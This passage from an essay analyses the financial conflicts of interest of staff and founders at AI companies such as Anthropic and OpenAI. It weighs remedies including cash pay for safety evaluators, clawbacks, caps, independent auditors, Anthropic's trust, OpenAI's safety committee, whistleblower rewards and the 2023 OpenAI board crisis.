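Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on how its Claude models should behave, accepted shares after Scholl challenged him about doing so. He agreed that owning shares creates a conflict of interest for safety staff and especially for leaders. But he wanted to be able to donate the money, and he also cited personal reasons such as security, freedom to change careers and helping his family. He planned to keep reconsidering the decision and perhaps sell or give up the shares later.

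A defender of cash pay could answer that a company can offer most of those benefits in cash. Carlsmith worried that if safety staff gave up their shares without compensation, their jobs would pay much less than other research jobs and attract fewer good people. Scholl's proposal avoids this problem if the company replaces the full value of the shares.

Carlsmith also noted that a salary can bias people, because an employee who makes trouble may lose it. Shares can put more money at stake, though. An evaluator who earns $400,000 a year loses $200,000 if she is fired and needs six months to find another job, while one with $10 million in shares loses $1 million if her warning lowers the price by 10%. A company could reduce evaluators' fear of dismissal by guaranteeing them two years' pay if it fires them.

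Another Anthropic employee thought that friends, colleagues and a prestigious job distorted judgment far more than shares did, and had not noticed shares influencing what they themselves argued for inside the company. That is weak evidence that shares had no influence, since the agents in the E-Settle experiment badly underestimated how far their role had moved their estimates. But those agents favored their clients even on a flat fee, which supports the employee's point about the working environment. Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would remove one source of bias, but they would still work for the company whose models they judge.

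She would also report to people who still own shares. Even if her finding were fair, a manager with $10 million in shares or a founder with $20 billion could still decide that it was not serious enough to stop a launch.

### What cash pay would cost

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering base salaries of more than $400,000. In the 2024 discussion, a participant put mid-level pay at large AI companies at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. That makes the share portion nearly $600,000, and it has probably grown since. The estimates below assume that the company replaces each year's new shares with the same value in cash. The annual revenue of $68 billion is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion multiplied by four.

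| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Shares replaced per person per year | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $3 million |
| Cash needed per year | $60 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The numbers of evaluators and the two higher pay figures are guesses, but a company this size could afford even the high estimate. In the middle case, paying all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees this way would cost about $6.4 billion, or 9% of revenue, so cost is a better argument against paying everyone in cash than against paying evaluators in cash.

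Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would cost a company less than the cash it pays out, because it doesn't have to issue the shares and its existing owners keep a slightly larger part of it. The real cost is any premium that evaluators demand for missing out on a rising share price. If they wanted 25% more, the premium in the middle case would be $75 million a year.

Paying evaluators in cash for future work leaves them with the shares they already own. They could sell vested shares to other investors once the lock-up allows, at no cost to the company. The company would have to convert unvested shares into cash at a price fixed in advance, so that nobody gains by keeping the share price high until the conversion. It would also need rules for people who change jobs, because an evaluator who expects to join an equity-paid team next year still has a reason to protect the share price.

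### Selling the shares or giving them away

A founder's wealth comes mostly from shares she already owns, so a change in pay would barely affect it. To reduce her stake, she would have to sell shares or give them away. The seven Anthropic founders own about 1.7 billion shares, worth about $140 billion at the offer price, and selling them all quickly would push the price down. The founders could keep their joint vote by holding on to 2% of their ordinary shares. A founder who started with $19.92 billion in shares and kept only that 2% would still have about $400 million in the company.

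An owner who sells gradually still has a reason to keep the price up until the last sale, as the study of vesting dates suggests. Before the listing, news reports said Anthropic was considering making ordinary employees sell through preset trading plans. Such a plan stops people from timing sales around private information, but they still know when the next sale will come. Selling also may not undo opinions the owner formed while holding the shares, as the experiment with lapsed commissions suggests.

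In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's assets without telling her what the trust holds. This works for someone with a varied portfolio, but a founder who puts in only Anthropic shares knows what the trust holds until the trustee sells them. American ethics rules therefore treat the assets a federal official puts into a blind trust as a conflict until the trustee disposes of them. An AI company that adopted blind trusts would need the same rule and a deadline for selling.

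Founders who have pledged shares to charity could instead give them irrevocably to a foundation. This would reduce the conflict most if the foundation sold the shares promptly and the donor had no say in how it invested. If the foundation kept them, the donor would still have a charitable reason to protect the share price.

Company matching can strengthen that reason. The employee who played down the effect of shares wrote that Anthropic gives relatively early staff three dollars for each dollar of equity they donate, on up to half of their equity. Suppose one of them has $10 million in shares and donates $5 million, and Anthropic adds $15 million in shares. If the charities keep all the shares, a 10% fall in the price costs them $2 million and the employee $500,000. Before the gift, the same fall would have cost the employee $1 million.

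The employee also argued that their own pledge changed little. Colleagues had set aside far more for similar causes, so someone who cared about those causes already had nearly the same reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If so, having one donor's foundation sell would not remove the charitable motive unless colleagues' foundations sold too.

### Holding periods and clawbacks

Some safeguards let leaders keep their stake but change when it pays out. For example, a company could make its leaders hold their shares until five years after they leave, so that they would not profit from hiding a danger just long enough to sell. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which American financial companies whose chief executives could cash out sooner had more exposure to risky mortgages and were more likely to get into financial distress.

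A long holding period delays when a founder can sell her shares, which keeps her wealth tied to the company. This helps with dangers that would damage the share price within a few years. It helps less when releasing a model is good for the company and bad for other people, because a founder who can't sell for a decade still benefits from the release. She could also get around the restriction by borrowing against her shares or buying financial contracts that pay out if the price falls, unless the company bans both.

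A clawback lets a company reclaim pay, usually when executives earned a bonus based on accounts that turned out to be wrong. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, matched 236 American companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily with 236 similar ones that did not. After companies adopted clawbacks, their managers relied less on optimistic accounting estimates, which auditors and regulators might question. But they made deeper cuts to research, advertising and similar spending, which also raise this year's profit and break no accounting rule.

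The shift occurred in 58% of the companies with clawbacks and 30% of the others. Total manipulation did not fall, and by the researchers' measure it rose slightly. Companies that cut spending after adopting a clawback had better profits and share returns, but the advantage disappeared after three years. The shift occurred mainly in fast-growing companies and those with many short-term investors. An AI company that has just listed could fit both descriptions.

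Nasdaq has required listed companies to have a clawback policy since December 2023, so Anthropic needs one. The required policy covers pay that depends on financial results, but not shares that vest over time. A safety clawback would need its own trigger, such as a leader concealing a test result or releasing a model without a promised test.

The accounting evidence suggests that if a company can take back pay for hiding a bad result, managers may stop falsifying results and instead skip the tests most likely to produce bad ones. Chan and colleagues also cite an argument that reported errors may fall after a company adopts a clawback because managers become reluctant to admit them. A safety clawback that applied whenever the company disclosed an incident would likewise give leaders a reason not to disclose it. It would be safer to exempt incidents that leaders report promptly and recover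 pay only for concealment.

### Caps on gain

Until October 2025, OpenAI capped its investors' and employees' returns. Legal scholar Gad Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that such caps are often ineffective or easy to avoid.

A cap on dividends or sale proceeds still lets owners profit in other ways. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, and such an investor may mainly want early access to the technology or a customer for its chips and computing power. In one survey, only 11% of corporate investment arms put financial returns ahead of these strategic aims. A leader can also own part of a supplier, as Altman did with Helion.

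Another problem is that a cap changes an owner's attitude to risk. In Weiss's example, two people each own half of a start-up worth $100 million. Its managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by reducing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million. The feature adds $5 million on average, so an owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it.

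| Cap on the other owner's payout | If the feature pays off | If it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | $2.5 million |

A cap of $50 million makes the other owner oppose a feature that would benefit both the company and the public. The highest cap has no effect, and the lowest makes that owner indifferent.

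By the same reasoning, a cap can favor safety when the gamble is a rushed launch. Suppose the launch is equally likely to raise the company's value to $140 million or lower it to $80 million. An owner without a cap expects to gain $5 million from it. An owner with a $50 million cap would receive $50 million or $40 million, so she expects to lose $5 million and opposes the launch. A cap near what an owner already expects to receive therefore discourages any gamble, the opposite of an option's effect. Such a cap helps when the danger comes from moving too fast, but it also discourages safety spending that might not pay off.

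A very low cap is harder to criticize on these grounds. If a founder with 240 million shares could keep only $1 billion, she would lose nothing unless the price fell below $4.17. An AI company would struggle to impose such a cap on existing shares without the owners' consent, and the cap might make it harder to recruit. The cap also lasts only if the people who can remove it choose to keep it, as OpenAI's history shows.

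Since 2014 the European Union has capped bankers' bonuses at the size of their fixed salary, or twice that with shareholders' approval. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, studied 130 board members at 45 large banks. They found that banks made up for the cap by raising fixed pay, and found no reduction in risk-taking, though they called their evidence on risk "only suggestive". In *Study on Europe's top bankers*, Koetter argues that fixed pay acts like insurance for bankers, who get it however well they do. GlobalCapital's *Europe's bonus cap has weakened the banks* quotes British regulators' complaint that banks can't easily cut fixed pay when their finances worsen.

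Britain removed its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023. De Angelis and colleagues compared British banks with those in the European Union, which still had the cap. Total pay for top managers rose 18.7% relative to the European banks, with variable pay up 32.1% and fixed pay down 15.4%. They found little evidence that very large losses became more likely, but British banks borrowed more, and their share prices became more sensitive to the overall market. These changes suggest the cap had restrained some kinds of risk. They add that the 2014 cap had not constrained most banks outside Britain, which would have made its effects hard to detect.

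After a ten-year limit on bankers' pay ended, the variable share of top managers' pay rose almost twice as much at the British banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013. The limit had not changed what those banks preferred. At an AI company, a cap on new shares relative to salary would probably also raise salaries. That would be an improvement for risk evaluators, but it would change little for founders, because their wealth does not come from annual pay.

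### Pay tied to safety

A company can add a bonus for meeting safety targets without changing anyone's shareholdings. Many large companies already tie pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined 97 companies in the S&P 100 index and found that 52.6% used such goals in their chief executives' pay for 2020. Only about a quarter of those companies disclosed the weight they gave the goals, and most of the disclosed weights were between 1.5% and 3%.

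At those weights, the incentive would be tiny compared with the value of an AI employee's shares. A manager with a $400,000 salary, a 3% safety bonus and $10 million in shares would earn $12,000 for meeting the safety target, but would gain $100,000 from a 1% rise in the share price. The bonus would have to be $1 million to offset a 10% fall.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's deeper criticisms are that companies reward the few things they can measure, so executives neglect the rest, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether an executive earned the bonus. *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) gives evidence for the second point from companies in the S&P 500. Of the 247 that disclosed ESG targets, only six missed all of them, whereas companies missed all their financial targets 22% of the time. Meeting every ESG target was not significantly associated with better ESG scores from outside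 raters. Executives missed fixed numerical targets more often than targets left to the board's judgment, such as the part of the Microsoft chief executive's bonus that rewarded treating laid-off employees with dignity.

Companies may also use ESG goals to make executives' pay less risky. *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?*, a 2024 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that total pay varied less for executives whose pay depended more on ESG goals.

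Some evidence supports linking pay to social goals. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review, cites a 2023 study in which companies that linked pay to climate goals later reduced their emissions, though companies that already planned to cut emissions may have been the ones that adopted such pay. Emissions are also easier to measure than most social goals, and AI companies have few goals like that. A bonus for having few incidents rewards people for not finding or reporting them, and a bonus for the number of tests rewards easy tests.

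It would be better to tie bonuses to a specific act with a written record, such as finishing every promised test before a release. An outside reviewer could check the record, and if a test was missing, the company could withhold the bonus from everyone who approved the release. Skipping a test would then cost them money, although the people who interpret the results would still own the same shares.

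## Safeguards that move decisions to people without a stake

Besides changing what its leaders own, an AI company can give a safety judgment, or the decision itself, to someone who neither gains nor loses money from the outcome. The best evidence that this changes outcomes comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chooses and pays. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, some auditors were evidently not measuring anything. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, while taking the required measurements at a textile plant, the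 most common kind of factory, cost about $800.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years. They took 473 factories, put about half of them under the new system at random, and changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
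- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also visited factories under the old system without warning the factories' auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of those factories as within the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it, where a false reading attracts little attention.

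| | Factory chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that engineers found there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reporting by about four-fifths. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and their reports on assigned factories were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit than their reports under the old system. The improvement therefore did not come from firms that were already more honest joining the experiment.

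A firm that reports accurately on one factory and inaccurately on another in the same season probably knows that the second report is false. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate false reporting than about motivated reasoning.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with assigned auditors than at the others, with most of the difference in wastewater. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. One measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per liter at factories whose wastewater received no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A factory that far over the limit can cut its pollution a lot and still break the law. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations,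 which gave the dirtiest factories the most reason to act.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, their estimate dropped from 0.21 to 0.11. They consider the extreme readings genuine, since those factories had a history of violations.

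The sample was too small to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses themselves helped. But the bonuses would probably have achieved little if factories had still chosen their auditors, because they would have kept hiring lenient ones. Honest audits also mattered only because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the factories.

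AI companies could copy much of this, but some of it would work less well. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe the way a second engineer can remeasure a factory's smoke, though a second team could repeat a fifth of a company's safety tests and compare results. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to choose from, but few organizations can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities. An evaluator assigned at random would therefore soon meet the same company again and might want to stay on good terms with it.

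### Judging before knowing one's gain

Sincere bias needs a different remedy. People seem to distort evidence less when they weigh it before learning which answer pays. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) examined whether people would choose this protection for themselves, in experiments with 9,323 advisers.

Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A paid $2 with a 60% chance. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40% chance. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from B and learned which product would earn her a commission of 15 cents. If the draw paid nothing,

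chance that B is good = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%

so B was worth $1.00 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A. An adviser whose commission was for B then had to cost her client 20 cents to earn 15.

Advisers could choose whether to see the draw or the commission first, but all of them saw both before making a recommendation. When the choice was free, 45% of ordinary online participants and 55% of participants who said they worked in finance or law asked to see the draw first. When the researchers attached a cost to the choice, 30% of advisers paid to see the draw first and 41% paid to see the commission first.

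Each adviser had a 75% chance of getting the order they asked for, which made it possible to separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose it. Among advisers who got their choice and faced a conflict of interest, those who had asked to see the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked to see the draw first. There was no such gap among advisers who got the opposite order. Seeing the evidence first therefore helped even advisers who had asked to see the commission first.

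A voluntary procedure would miss many of the people who need it most, which is a reason to make it compulsory. It also matters who writes the procedure. In another experiment, third parties decided whether advisers had to judge the product first. They required this more often when their own pay depended on the client doing well.

A 15-cent commission is easy to hide, but a manager at an AI company knows she owns $10 million in shares. The company could instead hide which model she is judging. It might mix test reports on its new model with reports on older and competing models, remove the names, and record her verdicts before telling her which was which. This would work better with reviewers from other teams, because someone who works on the model every day would probably recognize it.

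### Having to explain a decision

People with no financial stake in a decision may still say what a powerful audience wants to hear. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify a judgment to somebody else. They concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only if they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, want an accurate answer, and care more about how people reached their judgment than about the judgment itself.

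Tetlock's earlier experiments show why these conditions matter. People who expected to explain their political opinions to a liberal or a conservative shifted toward that listener's views, while those who knew nothing about the listener considered more sides of the issue. People who stated an opinion before learning they would have to explain it spent their effort defending it.

Most of this research involved students in short experiments. Thinking harder doesn't always improve judgment. In some studies, people who had to justify a prediction also gave more weight to irrelevant details.

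An engineer at an AI company usually knows whether her chief executive hopes for an early launch, so having to explain her results to him may only push her toward his view. Before testing starts, the company could tell her that an outside expert, chosen at random after she finishes, will question her about her methods.

### Four questions for any judge

The Gujarat experiment suggests four questions about anyone who is supposed to check an AI company: who chooses them, who pays them, what they can see, and what they can stop. The table applies these questions to the two audit systems, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and outside evaluators.

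| Judge | Chosen by | Financial position | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The factory | Paid by the factory | The factory's pollution | Nothing, but the regulator could act on the report |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Researchers, at random | Paid from a central pool | The same, and engineers repeated a fifth of the readings | The same |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | No stake in the company | Advance notice of certain major actions | No release directly, but it can replace four of seven directors |
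| OpenAI's committee | The foundation's board | The foundation owns about 26% of the company | Briefings from the company's leaders | Any release |
| Outside evaluators | Usually the company | Paid by donors or the company | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Nothing, but they may publish |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Members of the public can't hold a public benefit corporation's directors to account for neglecting its public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the company's reason for creating the trust. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and would later elect three. It now elects four of seven.

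#### How independent the trustees are

Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested, but this doesn't extend to the directors they elect, and listed companies often pay directors partly in shares.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors formally choose them. But the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that this could either protect the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

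*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he judged the company leniently as a trustee. But trustees who can expect a senior job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even though they own no shares. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave the trust would remove that reason.

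The other four trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and a scientist who studies the expansion of the universe. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Lerner and Tetlock's evidence suggests that people judge better when they answer to a well-informed audience, so the trustees would need access to experts who don't report to Anthropic's management. The company's safety policy now helps by letting the trustees request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

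#### What the trust can stop

Accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right, because the trust works through the directors it elects, who can outvote the other three.

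That route is slow. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that management must let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the chief executive approved a release, the trustees would have to hear of it, and then either persuade their directors to intervene or replace those directors. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which does not cover an ordinary product launch.

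The trust's majority also disappears when one of its seats is empty. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. For about five months, the directors chosen by disinterested trustees could not outvote the others. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

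#### Who can overrule the trust

The founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of ordinary votes, elects the other three directors. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that two of them are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

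Until then, the founders may be able to overrule the trust if employees vote with them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Employees have their own class of voting stock for a few specified matters. The trustees are disinterested, but the founders hold about $140 billion in shares at the offer price, and the employees' holdings are worth even more. The two groups would be most likely to oppose the trust when its independence mattered, such as when it stopped a profitable model.

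Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, both outside directors. One is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the other is a former White House official.

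Founders' control also helps safety by protecting the company from investors who would punish caution, and the same leaders chose November's training delay. But this benefit depends on the judgment of founders whose fortunes are in the company's shares.

The agreement that governs the trust was still private in early October. loops presumed that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, and called on Anthropic to publish the agreement. Outsiders can't judge how secure the trustees are without knowing how large that majority must be.

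### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit has a clearer right to stop a model than Anthropic's trust does. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The memorandum lets OpenAI's committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It also lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

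An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee reviews that decision afterward, so to stop a release it has to notice a problem and reverse a choice the company has already planned around. It learns about models largely from the people whose decisions it reviews. If Murati's testimony about the skipped review is accurate, this dependence is a weak point, because the committee may hear about a launch too late to halt it.

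William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment and Superalignment teams for three years, objects in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the chief executive could overrule the advisory group. He thinks decisions that risk a disaster should at least involve people without a conflict of interest. He adds that people who have spent years building something can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, even if they own none of it. Flat-fee agents in the E-Settle experiment favored their clients, which is some evidence for this.

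Saunders also writes that insiders did influence OpenAI's safety policy in one case. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the most dangerous level. He and several colleagues argued for a promise not to, and OpenAI adopted one. He writes that many or all of those who spoke up have since left.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

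Even if the two boards are kept separate, the foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's decisions because it owns about 26% of the company, worth roughly $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation. If halting a model lowered that valuation by 10%, the foundation would have about $22 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors would not lose that money themselves, but they might reasonably see protecting it as part of their job, just as founders might feel responsible for protecting money they have pledged to charity. The attorneys general anticipated something like this when they required directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Selling part of the foundation's stake would reduce the conflict, but it would also reduce the foundation's influence and its share of future profits.

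### Outside evaluators and legal duties

An evaluator who works for neither the company nor its owners comes closest to Gujarat's assigned auditors. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. A company can still decide which evaluators to invite and what to show them, so an evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

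Permanent access would weaken that threat, so Amodei's promise to place evaluators inside Anthropic matters. Mowshowitz read the prospectus in October and thought Anthropic would do this by itself but would wait for the rest of the industry before doing much else to slow down. The evaluators can't stop a release. METR published doubts about Anthropic's danger threshold just before the company changed its position, but it is unclear whether those doubts caused the change.

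California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, puts some outside pressure on large developers. It requires them to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer can still weaken its framework over time, but it must publish each new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes the change easier to see.

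Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, at about $130,000 a minute. Like the weak fine in the pollution task, this could lead a company to treat a broken promise as a business expense, although the company might lose more money from customers leaving if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety rules.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter, requiring providers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a code of practice that calls for independent outside evaluation in most cases. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, using experts it appoints rather than ones the company chooses. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would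 be about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion.

### Employees who report to outsiders

Outside judges often depend on insiders to tell them where to look. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had brought 17% of them to light, more than the companies' auditors or the stock market regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure, or had their duties substantially changed.

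Money seems to overcome some of this reluctance. American law lets people who report fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers. This law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap could have other causes, such as more health care employees seeing the bills. But Philip Berger and Heemin Lee reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 paper on a later law, which rewards people who report violations of securities law. They compared companies newly covered by such rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws, and estimated that accounting fraud at the newly covered companies fell by 12% to 22%.

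The federal securities program pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Suppose an employee with $10 million in shares of an AI company reports that the company misled investors about a safety test, and the share price falls by 10%. She loses $1 million, but a 20% reward on a $50 million penalty would bring her $10 million.

The AI laws would give her no such incentive, because neither California's nor Europe's protections include a reward. California's special protection from retaliation for reporting serious dangers covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The European rules protect a wider group, including contractors and former employees, and have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Even if California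 paid its whistleblowers 30% of the largest fine, she would receive $300,000, less than a third of what she lost on her shares.

Whistleblower rewards would also create a new stake, since some people would profit by calling a safe model dangerous. Accounting fraud has a legal definition, but a company that lowers its safety standards within its own published rules may have broken no law, so whistleblower programs offer little help there.

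### OpenAI's board crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had full legal power to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company and its board answered to no shareholders. Three of the four directors who removed him owned no equity. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

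The board could not sustain the dismissal because more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Losing those employees would have left OpenAI with almost no staff.

Many of those employees had a lot of money at stake that week. Investors were about to buy employees' holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who had $2 million to sell and thought the company had an even chance of collapsing without Altman stood to lose $1 million on average, while the three outside directors stood to lose nothing. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that employees believed the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. She thought some had supported his return because they were about to make a lot of money from the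 sale, and others because they loved their team or feared for their jobs.

Other evidence suggests that money was not the only motive. Microsoft offered to match employees' pay, so those who left might not have lost everything. The board gave almost no explanation for the dismissal, and an employee without shares could reasonably have concluded that it had acted recklessly. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and had a stake in the company, signed the letter three days later, writing that he regretted his part and had never meant to harm OpenAI. Concern for the company would explain his change of mind just as well as concern for his stake. News reports also described pressure from colleagues to sign, and investors were pushing for Altman's return.

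Saunders, who worked at OpenAI at the time, concluded that its governance had failed, and he lost trust in both the old board and the company's leaders. An outside review later found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. The crisis therefore tested whether a disinterested board could remove a chief executive, not whether it could stop an unsafe model.

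The sale probably made the revolt larger and faster, but nobody knows how many employees would have signed without it. Finding out would require comparing employees who had holdings to sell with recent hires who had none. Even that comparison might show little, because more than 90% of the staff signed, and many of them must have been fairly new.

Whatever the employees' reasons, the directors' legal power was of little use without staff who would keep working for them. Anthropic's trustees could similarly elect directors who would dismiss the chief executive, but they would need employees to support the dismissal, or at least tolerate it, and those employees own far more than OpenAI's did in 2023.

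A company could prepare for this by guaranteeing that a planned share sale would go ahead at the agreed price whatever the board decided, and by requiring directors to give staff their reasons within a day. Boards may also find it easier to use a narrower power, such as halting a single release. If OpenAI's committee did that and the share price fell by 10%, the employee with $2 million would lose $200,000, a fifth of what she stood to lose in 2023, and she would keep the same chief executive and colleagues.
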